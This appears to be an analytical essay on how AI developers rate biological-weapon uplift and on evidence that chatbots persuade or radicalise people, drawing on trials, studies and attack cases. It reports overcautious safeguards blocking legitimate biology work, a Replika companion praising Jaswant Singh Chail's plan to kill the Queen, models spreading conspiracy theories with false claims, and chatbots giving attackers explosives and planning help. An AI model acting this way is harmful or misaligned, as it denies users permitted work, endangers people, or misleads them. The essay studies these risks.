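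The trial was also flawed in a way that Anthropic doesn't mention, because no result could have reached the uplift that Anthropic itself defined as a significant risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have shown only a fourfold uplift. The result could still give Anthropic reason to be more or less concerned.

Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Experts from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic took as a sign that a model needed ASL-3, and 72% on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

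Anthropic released Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections while saying it had not yet determined whether the model required them. The company had begun preparing the protections for models it expected soon, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They include filters that check questions and answers during a conversation, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model. The filters focus on long chains of help with a weapon and don't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

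The trial by Hong and colleagues partly tested Anthropic's decision, because Opus 4 was among the models the volunteers could use, but the results came nine months after Anthropic had to decide. The upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task was 2.62, just inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. On that evidence alone, the ordinary protections might have been enough, but the comparison is inexact because the volunteers could switch between three companies' models, and Anthropic's ratio compares scores for plans, not success at tasks.

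### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

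OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly more capable. A company that waits for one dramatic improvement could therefore pass the threshold in small steps without noticing. This is a good reason to check the total change over several models, but it doesn't show where the threshold is.

The test results were less dramatic than the rating might suggest:

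- On 350 practical virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. All the models beat the human average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o.
- On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert with a PhD, who scored 42%.
- On questions about knowledge that people usually pick up only through practice, every model beat the 63% of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. None reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

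OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. But they thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These views don't fit well with the "High" threshold, which concerns novices. None of the tests OpenAI reported for the agent measured how well a novice did with it.

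OpenAI partly dealt with this by also preparing for the danger that a model could help experts make or modify known threats. It expected a serious attacker to need the model for weeks or months, so it combined filters with account monitoring over time.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same cautious rating, again without definitive evidence, according to its *GPT-5* system card. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* still rated two of its models "High" for biology and chemistry.

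### Known and novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of very rare human expertise.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace a scarce expert. Hong and colleagues tested models from more than a year earlier, so their interval can't confirm or refute the CB-1 rating.

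A laboratory trial with beginners wouldn't settle the question of novel weapons either, because CB-2 is about replacing experts. Anthropic relies heavily on the judgement of specialists who work with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2. It objects that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no outside check of its conclusion. Those are serious weaknesses in evidence that few other people can examine.

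Anthropic's confidence has also varied. The *Claude Fable 5* system card from June 2026 calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again expresses some uncertainty.

This looks less cautious than Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to put Opus 4 in the stricter class because it could not rule out danger. Anthropic might answer that it has again strengthened the safeguards, since Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For most users, the protections matter more than the label. But a threshold is less useful if a company can be this unsure about a model and still record it as below the threshold.

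### Acting without proof

The evidence gives critics of these decisions a strong case. Question scores don't measure physical skill, access to materials or intent, and Anthropic admits that trials of written plans are "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. When researchers tested physical work, AI helped little or not at all. A biologist whose legitimate question is blocked could fairly ask what the company has found to justify blocking it.

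Defenders of biology safeguards can reply that a company can lift an unnecessary restriction later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards cost users $50 million a year in lost work and that an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards would be worth having if they reduced the yearly chance of such an epidemic by more than 1 in 20,000. No trial with 153 people, or even 153,000, could measure such a small change in the chance of so rare an event.

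Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of new models. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. If developers had to wait for a laboratory result before adding protections, each model could lack them for much of the time it is in use.

Strict safeguards can also stop legitimate work, however. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's automated monitor for ChatGPT agent caught 84% of the biology content it was meant to stop, but 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI knowingly accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology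 and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. If Anthropic could safely remove that many blocks, most of them were probably stopping harmless questions. The change also shows that a company can correct excessive caution within months.

On balance, the case for acting early is convincing for biology, provided that companies keep testing and relax restrictions that prove unnecessary. It depends on how severe and permanent the harm could be, because the measured uplift is too uncertain to justify much by itself. It also depends on a plausible explanation of how the model could lead to disaster, since otherwise anyone could justify any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

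In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions against a biological danger that they said they hadn't established. Neither company has a threshold for radicalisation, so no test result could trigger the same precaution against it. They can defend this difference on the grounds that radicalisation has a smaller worst case, but not by claiming that they have measured the danger from biology.

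## Experiments on AI persuasion and what they show about radicalisation

The largest study of AI persuasion had 76,977 participants, about 500 times as many as the biggest laboratory trial of AI help with biology. The persuasion studies leave little doubt that a chatbot can change someone's opinion about a tax or a conspiracy theory within ten minutes, but none measured whether a chatbot can make anyone violent.

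### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the studies, like DeepMind's, assign people to groups at random and have them rate their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The control group often chats with an AI about something unrelated instead of reading cards. If agreement averages 61 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 51 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points.

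Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect is left. A few also measure behaviour, as DeepMind did.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 and nobody else moved. A dangerous effect on a few users would hardly show in the average. OpenAI's old persuasion grades would have missed it too.

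### Political persuasion in the UK

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Nineteen language models, from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants could have collected their fee after two exchanges, so most continued by choice.

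The average version of the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also tried to find out what makes a model more persuasive:

- **Size:** a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
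- **Later training:** two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, shifted opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points.
- **Choosing between replies:** the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models.
- **Instructions:** telling the model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.
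- **Personal information:** knowing the user's views or background added only about 0.4 points.

Picking the best reply raised a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An extremist group therefore doesn't need a frontier model, or a developer's permission, to get a chatbot that argues well. This weakens the case for treating persuasion as a frontier risk, the only kind the EU's Code covers, but doesn't reduce the risk itself.

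More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

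The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion. The preprint first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and its current version reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in the job.

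| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

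The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of its information was wrong.

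In a separate experiment on behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

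The results are strong evidence that one conversation with a chatbot does not permanently change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about someone who returns to the same chatbot every evening for a year, because each conversation could renew the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

They also warn that it would be hard to get people into 14-minute text conversations outside a paid survey. That is a serious obstacle to mass persuasion, and it may matter more than how well the model argues. But it doesn't apply to the lonely man who spends months complaining to a chatbot about a minority, because he sought out the conversation himself.

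His case differs from these experiments in another way. In the experiments, the AI won by making many factual claims about public policy. Extremist recruiters also offer friendship, status and a sense of purpose, and a 15-minute argument with a stranger can't show how well a chatbot would provide those.

### Opinions and actions

Signing a petition tests whether a change of opinion leads to action, although it is a long way from violence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to support real causes. To sign a petition, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

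The researchers found no sign that the chatbots that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Supplying information was among the best of these strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. With so few combinations to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but a strong one looks unlikely.

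Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If the same holds for violence, a study of whether chatbots make people's views more extreme could miss the more dangerous effect, which would be to push someone who already approves of violence into acting.

That may well not hold, because a signature takes a minute and carries no risk, whereas an attacker may lose his freedom or his life. The experiment gives good reason to distrust changes of opinion as a measure of action, but it can't show how easily a chatbot could persuade someone to take such a risk. In DeepMind's study of Gemini, opinions were also easier to change than behaviour, even when the behaviour was only a small donation.

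### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Experiments with conspiracy theories support the earlier point that persuasion can draw people out of extreme beliefs as well as into them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment and found that the effect hadn't measurably faded after two months.

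Even people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview lowered their belief in it by 5.8 points on average, although the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. This is encouraging for efforts to change extremists' minds, because conspiracy theories are often part of extremist ideologies. For example, the man who murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch in 2019 named his manifesto after one.

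The exact figures need some caution because the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, as Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, rather than the original 2,190, and still show belief falling by about 20%. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in several ways and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes.

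*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees with them. This comes from an exploratory reading of conversations with 336 participants, so it is much weaker evidence than the conspiracy experiments. But those experiments tested whether people thought a story was true, and a person who hates a minority may care little about any single fact.

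Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and usually allowed the model to lie.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
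|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. However, more people moved at least 40 points away from the theory (16%) than towards it (7%) with the unprotected model. Still, 7% is a large share for one short conversation, and an average would not show it.

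Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but barely changed how well it refuted them. This may seem to conflict with the British finding that invented facts added nothing to persuasion. A likely explanation is that most tax debates have good, true arguments on both sides, while few such arguments support the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people.

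With the instruction, the model could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. This matters for radicalisation because a chatbot could, without lying, recount only the real crimes committed by members of one minority.

Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 complied with the request to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief in it by 14 points. Developers therefore have considerable control over whether a model will try to persuade people in this way. They could easily test whether a model complies with such requests before release, just as they test whether it refuses dangerous biology questions.

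Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the harm. After the unprotected model had promoted a theory, a second AI conversation corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for short-lived false beliefs, but the correction came within minutes and from the same researchers. An isolated user may never receive a correction, or may have learned to distrust it.

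Two things limit what these experiments show about recruitment into extremism. Participants who came to believe a theory were only slightly more willing to post about it on social media, so belief again changed more than behaviour. The experiments that refute theories also depend on people who agree to hear the other side, but someone becoming an extremist can choose a chatbot that agrees with him.

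### From extreme opinion to violence

Researchers who study radicalisation treat opinion and action separately. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who justify violence for it, to a few who feel a personal duty to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to terrorists.

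Extreme opinions and violent action don't always go together. Most people who justify violence never commit any. Some people join a violent group for a friend, for excitement or for a place to belong, with no strong ideology at first. A chatbot could therefore make many people's opinions more extreme without causing an attack, or contribute to an attack without changing anyone's ideology much.

Opinion still has some connection with violence. Thomas, Stothard and colleagues found that, across 21 countries, people who believed anti-immigration conspiracy theories were more likely to endorse both conventional protest and violent action against immigration. This doesn't show that the beliefs came first, and people can endorse violence in a questionnaire without risk or effort.

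A persuasion experiment can measure whether a chatbot makes more people think political violence is justified, but not how many more attacks will follow. Suppose that 2% of a country's 50 million adults hold this view, and that 50 of these 1 million people carry out an attack each year. A chatbot then raises the share to 3%, which adds 500,000 people. If the newcomers are as likely to attack as the others, there will be 25 more attacks a year. If they are mostly people who would tell a survey that violence is justified but would never hurt anyone, there may be no additional attacks.

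Even the share of people who support violence is hard to measure. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. If 0.1% of respondents tick the wrong box, they could easily outnumber the real extremists in a sample.

### Why a direct trial is out of reach

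The obvious solution would be to count acts of violence instead of opinions. The trouble is that violence is rare, and the number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group with the outcome, and p₂ is the same share for the AI group. The number 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist).

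Suppose first that AI raises success at some laboratory task from 5% to 15%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or about 140 people per group, which a university could recruit.

Suppose a chatbot doubles the share of people who commit a violent attack, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.0000000001, or about 2.4 million people per group. The whole trial would need about 4.7 million people, some 60 times as many as the largest persuasion study. An effect of this size would still be serious, because it matches the earlier example in which 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users become violent.

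The result would depend on very few of those participants, because the trial would compare about 24 attackers in the control group with about 47 in the AI group. If just 1% of each group stopped replying, the researchers would lose track of 24,000 people per group, and a handful of attackers among them could change the result. The researchers would also have to follow everyone for years, since radicalisation can be slow. Detecting smaller effects would be infeasible, since a rise of 10%, from 1 to 1.1 attackers per 100,000 people, would require about 165 million people per group.

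The ethical problem is worse than the practical one. If the chatbot doubled the rate of violence, the experiment would itself produce about 23 attackers. Researchers normally deal with deception by telling participants the truth at the end, as those in the conspiracy experiments did, but that would be too late if a participant had already killed someone. Researchers would also have to step in whenever a participant seemed dangerous, which would prevent the outcome they wanted to measure. The same concerns apply on a smaller scale to intermediate steps. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues used mock social media posts so that nobody would spread conspiracy theories in public.

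The biology trials also relied on substitutes for a real attack. Developers who accept that kind of indirect evidence for biology can't reject it for radicalisation simply because it is indirect.

There is a reason to trust tests of laboratory skill more than measures of extreme opinion. Someone who can't do the laboratory work can't make a virus without finding a person who can, so these tests measure something that a biological attack requires. Extreme opinions are a less reliable guide to violence, because most people who hold them never attack anyone and some attackers don't hold them strongly.

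### What researchers can test instead

#### Attitudes closer to violence

Researchers could measure attitudes that are closer to violence than views on taxes, such as whether people think killing is justified or see members of a group as less than human. A trial would be a manageable size, needing about 430 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who justify violence.

Deliberately raising people's approval of political violence would be hard to defend, even with a correction afterwards. Trying to lower it is easier to justify. Researchers could recruit people who already approve of political violence and test whether a chatbot that challenges them reduces their approval more than one that only listens. A positive result would show that what a chatbot says can affect this attitude, but not that a chatbot could raise approval as much as lower it.

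AI persuasion trials reliably show which chatbot changes attitudes more. They are much less reliable for forecasting violence, because effects on opinion did not even predict which chatbot got more signatures on a petition.

#### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid putting people at risk by having a language model play a vulnerable user. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct experiment on radicalisation by AI. The researchers created 3,309 characters from real people's answers to an American social survey and had a small Llama model play each one. A second copy of the model then tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept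 violent protest or go to war for the belief.

The characters became more extreme on all of these measures than those in neutral conversations. Reinforcing a belief that a character already held had a larger effect than promoting one it had thought unimportant. The change also spread to related beliefs. When the second model criticised people who disagreed, the characters became especially willing to accept violence.

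This fits the worry about a chatbot that agrees with a lonely man and adds to his grievances, but the beliefs tested were often trivial. The important ones included the idea that retirement improves people's quality of life, and one of the unimportant ones was that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Hardly any real person would go to war over either. If a small model becomes readier to do so, that probably reflects how easily it follows the direction of a conversation, not how people behave. Seckin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could manipulate one another, and the experiment suits that question better.

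Simulated users are more useful for testing the chatbot than for predicting how a real person would respond. A tester can script a user who grows angrier over 200 messages and check whether the chatbot still objects at the end or has begun to agree that someone should be punished. The simulated user doesn't have to change its mind realistically, because the test measures what the chatbot writes. It would also cover the kind of slow, private conversation that experiments on human volunteers leave out.

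The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack, has begun work of this kind with a benchmark called Elevate. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising users who bring them a grievance. A poor score on such a test would show that a chatbot encourages violence, which is reason enough to fix it, but the score would not show how many people would act on that encouragement.

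#### Usage logs

A large developer's logs cover months of real use and include enough people for the two groups of 2.4 million calculated above, which together would be about 5% of 100 million users. Researchers could look for users whose language moves from complaint to approval of killing, and see what the chatbot had been telling them.

It is hard to tell from chat logs whether a chatbot's agreement makes users more extreme, because angry people may seek out chatbots that agree with them. A company could test for cause by randomly assigning users to different versions of the model. When a user starts to blame a minority for his problems, one version might gently disagree and another might suggest talking to someone he trusts. The company could then see which users were still expressing support for violence a month later. Neither version would encourage the user, so the ethical objection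 is far weaker.

Even then, the logs would not show who went on to commit violence. Someone may stop mentioning violence because he has changed his mind, or because he has moved to another service. To find out who became violent, the company would have to match its users with police records, gravely invading the privacy of millions of innocent people. Logs can also fail to reveal an attacker in advance. Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account eight months before its user killed eight people in Canada, but said it had seen nothing pointing to an imminent attack. Only the companies hold the full logs, so outsiders would have to rely on them to look for the problem and publish what they found.

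## Attackers who used chatbots, and tests of whether chatbots help them

Researchers can't run a trial with acts of violence as the outcome, but they can study past attacks. In most known cases, the attacker wanted practical advice from a chatbot. A chatbot seems to have strengthened someone's wish to attack in far fewer cases, and those are harder to interpret.

### Twelve incidents in Europe and North America

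*Tell me how to make a bomb*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, analyses 12 violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. The plots involved 15 people. Six of the plots ended in completed attacks, which killed 12 people and injured at least 46, and the other six were foiled. Eleven of the 12 plots date from 2025 or later.

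ICCT looked for incidents with three features:

- The people involved were terrorists or violent extremists.
- They planned or carried out violence in Europe or North America.
- They used generative AI in preparing it. Using AI only to make propaganda doesn't count.

These rules leave out attacks in the rest of the world. They also leave out attackers who were persuaded by a chatbot that violence was justified but planned their attacks without its help. The list therefore can't show how often chatbots radicalise people.

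Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that tracks how extremists use the internet, made a wider count and found 30 cases with more than 70 deaths, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). Its report cites the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. An engineer in the group behind that attack had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives.

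Both totals include everyone who died in an attack whose planner used a chatbot, even if the attack would have been just as deadly without one, so neither measures the deaths that AI caused. For example, the engineer in Delhi might have managed with YouTube alone.

The attacks on ICCT's list were also small by the standards of the developers' frameworks. They killed an average of two people each. The six attacks together killed or injured at least 58 people, barely above the threshold that California's law sets for a single incident.

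The number of cases is growing, however. Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe the same rise in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. Part of the rise would have happened even if chatbots made no difference to terrorism, because attackers use popular technology like everyone else. Suppose the police uncover 50 plots a year, and the share in which plotters ask a chatbot for advice rises from 4% to 20%. The number of cases involving AI would rise from 2 to 10 with no additional plots. Investigators also now know to look for chatbot logs.

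Attackers known to have used a chatbot still seem to be a small minority. ICCT found eleven cases in almost two years across two continents, while Europol, the EU's police agency, recorded 58 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024 alone.

### Operational help and reinforcement of motive

ICCT looked for AI's role in preparing attacks, so most of its incidents are bound to involve operational help. GNET (2025), an article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, lists several such cases from 2025, including bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs and a mass stabbing at a school in Finland. The table sorts these and five other incidents, some of which fall outside ICCT's rules.

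| Incident | Reported use of a chatbot | Operational help? | Reinforcement of motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Told an AI companion about his plan | Little | Yes |
| Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | Asked about explosives | Yes | None reported |
| Palm Springs fertility clinic, May 2025 | Asked about explosives | Yes | None reported |
| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Planned a stabbing | Yes | None reported |
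| Near Miami airport, September 2025 | Believed he was on a mission for Gemini | Alleged | Alleged |
| Red Fort, New Delhi, November 2025 | Researched explosives | Yes | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Allegedly planned a shooting | Alleged | Unclear |
| Montreal, August 2026 (foiled) | Allegedly planned a school attack | Alleged | Unclear |

"None reported" is weak evidence that a chatbot had no effect on motive. Police and prosecutors look for proof that someone prepared an attack, such as a question about explosives. They have less reason to study or publicly describe months of sympathetic conversation about a grievance, because it usually doesn't prove preparation.

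The authorities may also learn about such conversations too late. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) notes that counterterrorism officials rely on intercepted communications, social media monitoring, behavioural assessments and informants. None of these is likely to pick up a private conversation with a chatbot. Varga believes that existing methods still work against extremists who deliberately use AI for propaganda or planning, but miss AI's influence on the user.

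It isn't clear how much practical difference the operational help made. In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that without more evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical". Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that he expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and more useful to lone attackers than to organised groups.

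There is now better evidence that attackers use AI, some of it from an organised group. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. She reports that the group has used AI since 2023 to make its bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. A former commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

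Those interviews record what experienced fighters believe AI did for them, but they don't measure its effect. Still, professional bomb-makers can judge technical advice better than the beginners in the biology trials could. Juelich argues that many small improvements can add up to a more dangerous organisation, though she doesn't claim that AI has produced a catastrophe.

Almost all this help concerned guns, knives and conventional explosives rather than CBRN weapons, and it wasn't radicalisation either, because the fighters were already fighting. It therefore belongs to neither of the risks that the ranking compares. A rise in such cases would be a good reason for developers to test whether their chatbots help with conventional attacks, which Juelich says Anthropic has begun to do, but it wouldn't show that chatbots often radicalise people.

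### Jaswant Singh Chail and his AI companion

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops shot hundreds of Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika and regarded as his girlfriend.

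Chail told the chatbot he believed he was meant to assassinate the Queen. It called this "very wise", according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). When he asked whether he could succeed even at Windsor, it told him he could.

Chail's exchange with the chatbot is unusually direct evidence of reinforcement, because he stated a plan to commit murder and the chatbot praised it. The chatbot gave him encouragement but little operational help, such as instruction in using a crossbow or climbing a wall.

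The messages don't show that the chatbot gave him the idea. Chail started using the app in December 2021, after he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, hoping to get close to the royal family. At his sentencing in 2023, the judge found that he was psychotic by the time of the offence, but that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic. He received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a secure hospital.

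Nobody can tell whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's approval. He had a grievance, a weapon and a serious mental illness. But the chatbot may have mattered partly because he confided in it instead of in a friend, who might have called the police or tried to talk him out of it.

An earlier ICCT article explains his attachment by the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit a computer program with empathy, motives and experience. It argues that AI is more likely to speed up the radicalisation of vulnerable people by accident than by design. That is a reasonable reading of this case, but it rests on one man. GNET has questioned whether Hall had enough evidence when he warned about terrorist chatbots. At one point Hall knew of no other case in the world in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. There have been several since, but most involve people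 looking for technical advice, so they do little to support the claim about radicalisation.

Chail's conversations took place almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need a frontier model's abilities to approve of a murder plan. Waiting until models are more capable before addressing radicalisation would therefore be a poor way to manage the risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge school shooting

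In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its staff noticed use linked to potential violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* criticises the company for not alerting the police. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* adds that OpenAI's safety team had recommended doing so. OpenAI said it didn't because it had seen no sign of an imminent attack.

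The ban shows that the user had discussed violence with ChatGPT and that OpenAI's monitoring could detect it. Digital Public Square, a nonprofit helping to build a test of chatbots, calls it an allegation that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

A ban doesn't show whether the user came to ChatGPT with a violent intention or developed it during the conversations, because a flagged account would look much the same either way. To find out, investigators would need the earlier messages, including the harmless ones, and evidence from the rest of the user's life, such as diaries and friends' recollections.

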